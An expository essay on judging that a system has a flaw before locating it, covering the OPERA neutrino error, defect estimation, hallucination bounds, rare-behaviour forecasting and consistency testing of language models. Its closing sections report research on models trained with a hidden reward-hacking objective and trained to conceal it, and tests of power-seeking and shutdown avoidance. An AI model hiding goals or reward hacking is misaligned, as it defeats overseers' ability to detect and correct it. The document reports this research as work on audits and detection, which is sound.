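In *Tragic Flaws*, Ballantyne distinguishes *existence knowledge*, knowing that there is a flaw in one's own thinking, from *identification knowledge*, which requires knowing which feature is the flaw. The chemist John Dalton moved from the first towards the second. He had long found colour names confusing, and people thought he was joking when he asked whether a flower was pink or blue. In his late twenties he noticed that a pink geranium looked sky-blue to him, questioned his friends, and discovered that his vision differed from theirs.

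Ballantyne also describes a pilot flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair her judgment. She couldn't notice the impairment, so her calculation of the remaining fuel will seem sound to her whether or not she is impaired. She should trust it much less than she would on the ground.

It is less clear how we should respond to admitting that we all have some unrecognised flaws. Ballantyne suspects that this should sometimes make us less confident, but he can't say by how much. He notes that people readily admit to blind spots about politics or religion as a whole, but are less willing to admit to them about capital punishment or the existence of God. Christensen's subject can work out how far to lower her confidence because she knows how many people the drug affects and how badly, but nobody has comparable figures for unrecognised flaws in general.

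### Which assumption to blame

When a scientific prediction fails, the fault may be in the theory, the equipment or the calculation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never test a single hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from a theory T, a physicist also needs assumptions A1, A2 and so on, about instruments, background conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, she can conclude only this:

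T is false, or A1 is false, or A2 is false, or …

This is an existential claim without a witness, like the engineer's conclusion that some component of her circuit is faulty.

The orbits of Uranus and Mercury show how hard it can be to choose between rejecting a theory and rejecting an assumption used with it. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets that affected Uranus. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predicted one, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and explaining the orbit required replacing Newton's theory.

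Duhem thought logic couldn't settle which assumption to give up, and he left the choice to the physicist's "good sense". Bayes' rule makes part of that judgment explicit. Suppose a theory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in a way that would explain a strange reading, and the equipment has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden fault that would explain it equally well. After the reading, an equipment fault is still 1,000 times more likely than a failure of the theory. The physicist can then reasonably say that the equipment is faulty before she finds out how.

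### The neutrinos that arrived early

Physicists faced such a choice in September 2011, when the team running OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too soon. Neutrinos are very light particles that can pass through the 730 km of rock between the two sites, and they should travel at almost exactly the speed of light. These seemed to have travelled faster than light by about 25 parts in a million.

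The team reported an early arrival about six times as large as its estimated uncertainty. Chance alone would produce such a result roughly once in a billion measurements if the estimate covered every source of error, but it could cover only the errors the team had thought of.

Many things had to work for the measurement to be right. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. CERN produced neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds. Any proton in a burst might have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected, so the team compared the shape of the bursts with the arrival times of some 15,000 neutrinos. They also needed the distance, which surveyors measured to within 20 cm, and the delay in every clock, cable and circuit at both ends.

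The team didn't claim to have overturned relativity, and said it would keep looking for errors that could explain the result. Other physicists soon gave reasons to expect an error.

One reason to doubt OPERA's result came from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away and became visible in 1987. If its neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by 25 parts in a million, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light, but they arrived within hours of it. Cohen and Glashow (2011) pointed out in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* that the star's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both observations could be right if the effect grew rapidly with energy. But OPERA saw no significant difference in speed between neutrinos with average energies of 13.9 and 42.9 gigaelectronvolts. An American experiment, MINOS, had earlier measured a speed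 slightly above that of light, but the uncertainty was large enough for this to be chance.

Cohen and Glashow also had a more direct argument:

1. A neutrino travelling faster than light would create pairs of electrons and positrons as it went.
2. It would lose about three-quarters of its energy each time.
3. At the speed OPERA reported, few if any neutrinos would therefore reach Gran Sasso with more than about 12.5 GeV.
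4. But OPERA was detecting many neutrinos with more energy than that.
5. So the neutrinos weren't travelling at that speed.

They wrote that they had refuted the faster-than-light interpretation. They didn't suggest what was wrong with OPERA's equipment, and they couldn't have worked it out from their argument.

Huo, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited*, confirmed the calculation by two methods for neutrinos of relatively low energy. *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011), a paper on the neighbouring ICARUS detector, gives a similar limit of about 13 GeV.

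The argument depends on premises such as the usual conservation of energy and momentum. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a kind of model in which faster-than-light neutrinos would avoid the energy loss. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) objects more generally that only another group's failure to repeat an experiment, not a theoretical argument, can disprove it. It accepts, however, that this argument rules out nearly all the models physicists had proposed.

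This objection is partly correct, since Cohen and Glashow hadn't proved the measurement wrong. But they relied on observation as well as theory, because the same detector had measured the neutrinos' energies. Anyone who accepted the reported speed had to explain how the energetic neutrinos had kept their energy during the journey. This made an error much more likely than the general success of relativity alone did.

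That autumn the OPERA team tested one suspected flaw, the statistical treatment of the long bursts used earlier. For two weeks CERN sent bunches only 3 nanoseconds long, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own bunch. Twenty neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. This ruled out the statistical treatment as the cause, but the test relied on the same clocks and cables as before.

In December 2011 the team began measuring the delay in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to the underground detector. The delay was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012, they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light was reaching the receiving circuit, so it responded late, which made the neutrinos' travel time seem shorter than it was.

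The detector's main clock also ran slightly fast, which made neutrinos seem to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds later than they did, depending on when in the clock's cycle they came. This partly offset the cable fault, which alone would have made the neutrinos seem to arrive even earlier.

The team still had to find out whether the cable had been loose while they were collecting data. Some cosmic-ray particles called muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain, crossing OPERA and then LVD, a detector 160 metres away. The difference between the times the two detectors recorded for the same muon had jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. The fault had therefore affected all the neutrino data.

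After correcting for both faults, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and an uncertainty of about 8 from the equipment. This result is consistent with the speed of light and agrees with the separate measurement by Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*.

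Someone who said in October 2011 that OPERA's measurement contained a mistake was right and had good evidence. Demanding that she first identify the faulty cable would have been unreasonable, because the team itself took months to find it, even with full access to the equipment.

### A crystal that experts dismissed

Experts have also used this reasoning to reject a correct observation. In April 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed sharp spots, which meant that the atoms were arranged in an orderly way. But the spots looked the same after a tenth of a full turn. Crystallographers believed that the atoms in every crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, and a theorem shows that no such pattern can have this tenfold symmetry.

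Many colleagues concluded that Shechtman had made a mistake. The most likely mistake was overlooking twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at an angle and produce a misleading combined pattern. He had looked for twins and found none. Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, still defended explanations of this kind until his death in 1994. By then, other laboratories had reproduced the result and made larger, more perfect samples. Shechtman won the same prize in 2011.

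The theorem and the observation were both correct. The false premise was that an orderly arrangement of atoms must repeat at regular intervals. Every crystal that crystallographers had studied for seventy years had fitted this premise, so their first reaction to Shechtman's pattern was reasonable. But the premise was a generalisation from past cases, and some of them treated it as no less certain than the theorem.

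Pauling's mistake was to keep the same view as the evidence changed. Each failed search for twins and each new sample weakened the case that an undiscovered error had produced the pattern. OPERA's critics would have had to reconsider too if ICARUS had also recorded neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early.

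## Estimating defects that nobody has found

OPERA's critics could argue that the measurement contained an error, but they could not say how many. There turned out to be two. Engineers who review software often want to know how many defects it has, because they have already found some and must decide whether to look for more. The defects they have found can help them estimate how many they have missed.

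### Two reviewers and their overlap

Two reviewers read the same design document separately. The first finds 24 defects and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists, so together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32.

The second reviewer found 20 defects, including half of the 24 that the first reviewer found. If she also found half of all the defects in the document, the total is about 40, of which about eight are on neither list.

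To put this as a formula, let N be the total, and let the reviewers have chances p1 and p2 of finding any given defect. On average the first finds n1 = N × p1 and the second n2 = N × p2. If one reviewer's finding a defect makes no difference to the other's chance of finding it, they share m = N × p1 × p2 on average. Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third gives

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40.

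Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch has marks.

The evidence that the reviewers missed something is stronger than the evidence that they missed exactly eight. If there were only 32 defects, the second reviewer would have found all eight that the first missed, but only half of those he found. We can calculate how likely an overlap of exactly 12 is for different totals, treating her 20 finds as a random selection from all the defects:

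| Defects in the document | Chance that the lists share exactly 12 |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2% |
| 36 | 18% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 60 | 2% |

A total of 40 defects fits best, but 36 fits nearly as well and 50 is quite possible. For this reason, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson prefer a range to a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002).

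The method allows one reviewer to be better than the other, but it makes several other assumptions:

- Nobody changes the document between the two readings.
- The reviewers list only real defects, and can tell when two entries describe the same one.
- They work independently. If they confer, they will share more defects and the estimate will be too low. If one checks the arithmetic and the other the wording, they will share fewer and it will be too high.
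- Each reviewer is equally likely to find every defect.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose a document has 20 easy defects and 20 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy defect and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy defects and 2 hard ones, and about 16 defects are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 24, which is roughly what they have found between them, so they will think they have finished, but they have missed about 16 defects, nearly all of them hard.

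### Checks against documents with known defects

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested these estimates on eight versions of software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had read each version. The researchers combined the readers' lists of defects for every possible team of two or more, and compared the resulting estimates with the true totals.

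For pairs of inspectors, the formula above gave a median estimate 45 per cent too low, equivalent to estimating 22 defects in a document that contains 40. The researchers also tried more elaborate formulas, some of which allow defects to differ in difficulty, but none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Some occasionally gave wild overestimates, including one for a team of three that was 15 times the true number.

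Briand and colleagues recommend the *jackknife* estimator when there are four or more experienced inspectors. It uses the number of inspectors who found each defect. If many defects appear on only one of five inspectors' lists, all five have probably missed others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that most evaluations recommend this estimator, but that there is too little experience of using it in practice.

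Knowing that a method usually errs in one direction is not enough to correct a particular estimate. Briand and colleagues tried to compensate for underestimation by adjusting the estimates for each document by the typical error on the others. The median error fell, but for pairs using the basic formula the variance of the errors tripled. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been fairly accurate were now too high.

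El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, used simulations to find out when two reviewers give accurate estimates. They recommend the statistician Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives about 39 for the reviewers who found 24 and 20 defects, and it still gives an estimate when two reviewers find no defects in common. The simulated documents each had 30 defects. In the results below, each reviewer had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one.

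| Hard defects among the 30 | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | −27% |
| 20 | −53% |
| 30 | −73% |

In the last row, all the defects are equally hard to find, as the method assumes, but the estimate still fails because the reviewers find too few defects. If each reviewer finds two, with none in common, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 3 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1 = 8 defects.

A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger imagine an organisation that repeats any inspection that finds less than 57 per cent of the defects. If inspectors find 20 out of 30, they have found 67 per cent and can stop. An estimate of 24 defects would be 20 per cent too low, but they would still stop, because they would think they had found 83 per cent. In the simulations, using Chapman's formula to decide led to better decisions overall than the usual practice of never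 inspecting a document twice.

Another approach is to plant some defects and see how many a tester finds. If she finds half of them, she has presumably found about half of the real ones too. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, but critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones, which again makes the estimate too low.

Capture-recapture estimates can be too high as well as too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, where people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. When Runeson and Wohlin later had people inspect computer programs, the same formula consistently gave overestimates, which they attributed to the inspectors having already found nearly all the defects. A reviewer therefore can't treat the estimate as a guaranteed minimum.

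Inspectors' own impressions may be useful too. Briand and colleagues mention a study that asked inspectors what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. This somewhat supports taking an expert's sense that "there's more in here" seriously, although other people can't check that sense the way they can check two lists.

### Failures seen only once

A company can also use its failure reports to estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. Suppose a help desk has sorted 200 reports about a program by kind of failure, and six kinds appear only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is the share of reports whose kind has appeared exactly once, which is 6 ÷ 200, or 3 per cent.

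I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. The method works because the next report can be compared to one picked at random from the 200. The picked report differs in kind from the other 199 only if its kind appears once in the collection, and the chance of picking such a report is 6 in 200. If all the reports come independently from the same source, the next report should have nearly the same chance of being of a new kind.

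The estimate is uncertain, especially when there are few reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee from David McAllester and Luis Ortiz whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many reports.

The 3 per cent is the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure, not the number of unseen kinds. There are probably several rarer kinds, because a single kind that caused 3 per cent of all failures would have had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 200 reports. The figure is not the number of defects either, because one defect can cause several kinds of failure. If the developers repair the program, the old reports may be a poor guide to the new version.

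### Thousands of tests without a failure

A tester who has never seen a program fail can still estimate how often it might. Suppose she runs it 3,000 times, with inputs chosen at random from those that customers use, and it never fails. If it failed once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, and the chance would be smaller at any higher failure rate. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n runs without a failure give a limit of about 3 ÷ n, so she would need three million such runs to lower the limit to 1 in a million.

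She needs the runs to be independent and typical of how people will use the program, and she must be able to recognise a failure. She would learn little from three thousand runs on nearly the same input.

The clean test doesn't show that the program is sound, since a program that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass it 74 per cent of the time. But it isn't evidence of a defect either. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test, and the true rate may be zero, so multiplying the limit by a million uses doesn't predict a thousand failures.

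Suppose instead that long experience with a program has shown its failure rate to be one in 100,000 uses. Over a million independent uses, we should expect about ten failures, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 per cent. We can say that the program is defective, and that it will almost certainly fail again, without knowing what is wrong with it or which use will cause the failure. Yet this program would pass the test of 3,000 runs 97 per cent of the time.

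Nor does 95 per cent confidence mean that the tester should be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below the limit. How sure she should be also depends on what she knew before the test. Imagine that 20 per cent of similar programs have a defect and the rest are sound:

| How often a defective program fails | Chance of a defect before the test | Chance of a defect after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
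| 1 in 1,000 runs | 20% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 20% | 19.5% |

The test is strong evidence against a defect that causes frequent failures, but it is almost no evidence against one that rarely causes any.

### False statements that follow from the training data

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a large collection of text to produce similar text. They sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce plausible statements that are false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the Good–Turing estimate to show, without identifying any false statement in advance, that models of a certain kind must hallucinate.

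Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Consider a model trained on 100,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday, and suppose 20,000 of these are about people who appear only once. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of further sentences like these would be about people who aren't in the training data.
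2. The model is *calibrated*. If we group sentences by how likely the model is to produce them, each group is as common in real text as in the model's output.
3. About 20 per cent of the model's sentences must therefore give birthdays that it hasn't seen.
4. It has no way of knowing which of these birthdays are right. For each new person there are 365 possible dates, and only one is correct.
5. So nearly 20 per cent of its sentences are false.

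No argument that applies to all calibrated models could give a much higher minimum error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes a procedure that memorises the training data and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate. The procedure would be useless as a language model, but it is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

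*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Vempala and others, extends the analysis to models that can answer "I don't know". It also connects errors in producing statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that can't reliably tell them apart can't be relied on to produce only true ones.

The theorem shows that a model can't match the frequencies of real text and also avoid falsehoods when many of the facts are arbitrary and rare. It doesn't show that every chatbot must make false statements, because a model need not be calibrated. One that repeated only birthdays from its training data, and otherwise gave no answer, could avoid these errors.

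The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can get new sums right. *Innovation* (2026), which re-examines the theorem, describes a weaker version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, within a limit.

The same paper points out that Kalai and Vempala's strongest result also assumes that all the unseen statements are equally likely to come up in future text. Without this assumption, the possible error in the bound grows with the training set, until the bound no longer rules anything out. This happens roughly when there are more training documents than unseen statements per fact. With 365 possible dates for each person, a few hundred documents would be enough. *Innovation* offers new lower bounds to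 complement the original ones.

Whether these false statements make the model defective depends on its specification. A calibrated model is working correctly if it is only meant to imitate the statistics of its training text. But if it is meant to give people true information, anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions can say before it produces any text that it will fail.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

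Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries, while the public sends it billions. A harmful response too rare to appear in the tests may therefore still occur after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from the smaller test. The method doesn't look for the cause of the behaviour, whereas investigators in an alignment audit might search a model for a hidden goal.

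A model can respond differently to the same query each time. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. Measuring this probability gives researchers more information than a pass or fail result, and lets them find signs of a problem in a test with no failures.

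Small risks add up over many queries, as they do over the statements in a long book. With queries, though, most of the risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous ones, and a small test may not include any of them.

The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

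| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | −2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | −1.78 |

When the queries become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold step, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries should have about a 1.7 per cent chance of producing the behaviour. In practice, the researchers score each elicitation probability p as −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, fit a straight line and extend it. Statistical theory predicts a nearly straight line for the extremes of many common distributions.

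To test this, they used another model to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than collecting many full responses.

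The forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest scores. But the first method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

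In a smaller experiment with full responses, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether any query would produce useful instructions more than half the time. They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different sets of background instructions. When no instructions in the test had made the model choose the harmful answer more than half the time, the forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by 14 percentage points on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

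These results support forecasts for a few hundred times as many queries as the test contained, and in some cases a few thousand. The researchers think the line would extend to billions, but they lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. People who want harmful instructions will change their requests when the first ones fail, and the forecast doesn't account for this. The forecast also depends on only ten scores, so it can be much too low if the test happens to miss an especially dangerous kind of query.

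### An estimate for one system and a rate for its kind

A reviewer could also estimate the number of undiscovered defects without comparing lists. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review of published studies which found that inspections catch 57 per cent of defects on average. If the 32 defects found are 57 per cent of the total, there are about 56 in all, and the reviewers have missed about 24. This is a base-rate estimate, as when an author expects mistakes in his new book because his earlier ones had them.

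The next table compares the two methods for three pairs of reviewers who have each found 32 different defects in all.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Shared | Missed, judging by the overlap | Missed, judging by the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 24 | 20 | 2 | 24 |
| 24 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 28 | 24 |

The capture-recapture estimate changes with the overlap, which is evidence about how thoroughly these reviewers searched this document, while the base-rate estimate ignores the overlap and stays the same. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) similarly distinguishes its own method, which needs several items to estimate the defect rate of a production process, from capture-recapture, which can assess a single item.

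The specific estimate isn't always more accurate. With only two reviewers, the overlap may suggest two missed defects when there are really twenty, and the average from other inspections is then a useful warning. But a reviewer who relies on the overlap can better answer the document's author if he asks how she knows it contains more defects. She can show him both lists, and he can argue that two entries describe the same defect or that the reviewers divided the work between them. If she has only the 57 per cent figure, he can fairly reply that it comes from other people's documents.

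The 3,000 tests that the program passed count slightly against its having a defect, so someone who still thinks it has one must be relying on other evidence, such as the record of similar programs. A developer who uses the method of Jones and colleagues, however, may have evidence of a problem in the model itself even if every test response was harmless, because she can measure how close some responses came to being harmful.

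## Testing learned systems without knowing the right answers

A developer who forecasts harmful responses must be able to recognise one when it appears. With many learned systems, people can't reliably tell a right output from a wrong one, a difficulty software testers call the *oracle problem*. Grandmasters can't check the judgement of a chess engine that plays far better than they do, and nobody yet knows whether a forecast for 2035 is right. No one can write a full specification for "a helpful answer" either. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), new text for testing language models is plentiful, but labelling the right answers by hand is expensive.

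When a learned system fails, there may be no faulty line of code to find. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts ordinary programs, where a failing test points to a place in the code, with language models, where the cause may lie among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If naming a defect means identifying its cause, hardly anyone could call a language model defective under the witness requirement, however badly it behaved.

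### Two outputs that can't both be right

Suppose a program counts 212 people in a photograph of a crowd and 205 in its mirror image. Mirroring doesn't add or remove anybody, so the tester knows without counting the crowd that at least one of the counts is wrong.

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, or alter it in a known way, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report that appeared online in 2020, proposed it as a way to test programs without an oracle, which is a means of determining the correct output.

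In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to two systems that do the same job. If another program counts 220 people in the original photograph, at least one of the two programs is wrong, but the mistake may be in the other program. The mirror-image test gives a stronger result because it shows that the original program made a mistake. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both systems make, which is a serious risk if they learned from the same data. Crandall and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using independently written programs for F_24.

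A tool called LLMORPH tests language models against 36 metamorphic relations. For example, rewording a sentence should not change whether a model classifies it as positive or negative. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 test runs on three older models, GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, with an average failure rate of 18 per cent. The rate reached 80 per cent for some relations.

Some of these alarms were false, because a new wording can change the meaning or two different answers can both be acceptable. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

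Even an unreliable relation can show that a model makes mistakes. If 70 per cent of its alarms are false and the alarms are independent, the chance that ten alarms are all false is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 per cent. A tester who sees ten alarms can then be about 97 per cent sure that the model made at least one mistake, but only 30 per cent sure that any particular alarm is real.

### Chess engines, forecasts and bail

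Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this method to tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating shouldn't change.

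Among 200,000 such positions, turning or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a real master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After Black played the engine's recommended move, the estimate fell to zero. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

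Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models for forecasts, scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1, and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation total 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
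| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the rewording test, random variation between answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it first denied bail but changed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Suppose the new decision was to grant bail. If the suspect deserved bail with the worse record, he also deserved it with the better one, so the refusal was wrong. If he didn't deserve it with the worse record, granting it was wrong. At least one of the two decisions was therefore wrong, and the researchers can show this without knowing whether the suspect deserved bail.

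### Probabilities that total more than 1

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win an election and, in a separate conversation, 0.7 that somebody else will. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should total 1, but they total 1.2. So at least one forecast is too high by 0.1 or more. If the candidate's true chance is 0.5, only the forecast of 0.7 is wrong. If it is 0.3, only the forecast of 0.5 is wrong, and if it is 0.4, both are.

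Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50% and 70% to two election results, exactly one of which must occur. If the model's owner will buy £1 tickets on each result at a price equal to the model's probability, a bettor who knows nothing about politics can profit. She sells him both tickets for 50p and 70p, then pays out £1 on the result that occurs, making 20p whoever wins. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them.

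The tester can even improve the two forecasts without knowing which is at fault. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Taking 0.1 off both forecasts lowers the score whatever the result:

| Forecasts | Brier score if the candidate wins | Brier score if somebody else wins |
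|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The adjustment is guaranteed to improve the forecasts as a pair, but it can make one of them worse. If the candidate's true chance was 0.5, the adjustment makes the one correct forecast wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this method to ten rules. They counted a violation when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation. o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the negation rule for 58 per cent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles.

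Newer models are still inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about the next day's stock returns. They calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, which ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2.

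How the researchers asked the questions greatly affected consistency. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent made its forecasts less consistent, while asking all 14 questions together removed nearly all of the inconsistency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports that most of the models tested did very well on two consistency measures. A violation rate therefore describes a model under a particular set of questions and instructions.

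Models that are less consistent also tend to be less accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by consistency and by Brier score, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that overall inconsistency correlated with Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Their best single predictor was a rule about conditional probabilities, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation rule was a poor predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6 for questions from forecasting websites but a negative correlation for questions based on news.

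The correlation arises partly because better models do better at both. It also compares whole models, so it is little help in identifying which of a model's forecasts are wrong.

### Consistent and still wrong

A useless engine that rated every chess position as a draw would pass every check that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent passes several of their checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Her forecasts are perfectly consistent, because a probability distribution can assign a probability of 1 to an absurd outcome.

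In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. One of them, which used a language model without special training, removed every inconsistency they measured but made the forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 4 per cent. For their own method, they trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This improved the Brier score by 9 per cent, although some inconsistencies remained.

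Improving a system on one check can make it worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained to forecast accurately became more consistent overall but worse on negation.

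### Auditing a model for a hidden fault

A model may also have learned to pursue an aim its developers didn't intend, even though each of its answers looks reasonable. An *alignment audit* searches for such hidden or unintended behaviour. To find out how well audits work, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective involving *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. They trained the model to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams detected the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. One technique that Marks and colleagues introduced is to have the model write the user's next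 message instead of its own reply. The message may reveal something the model was trained to hide in its own replies.

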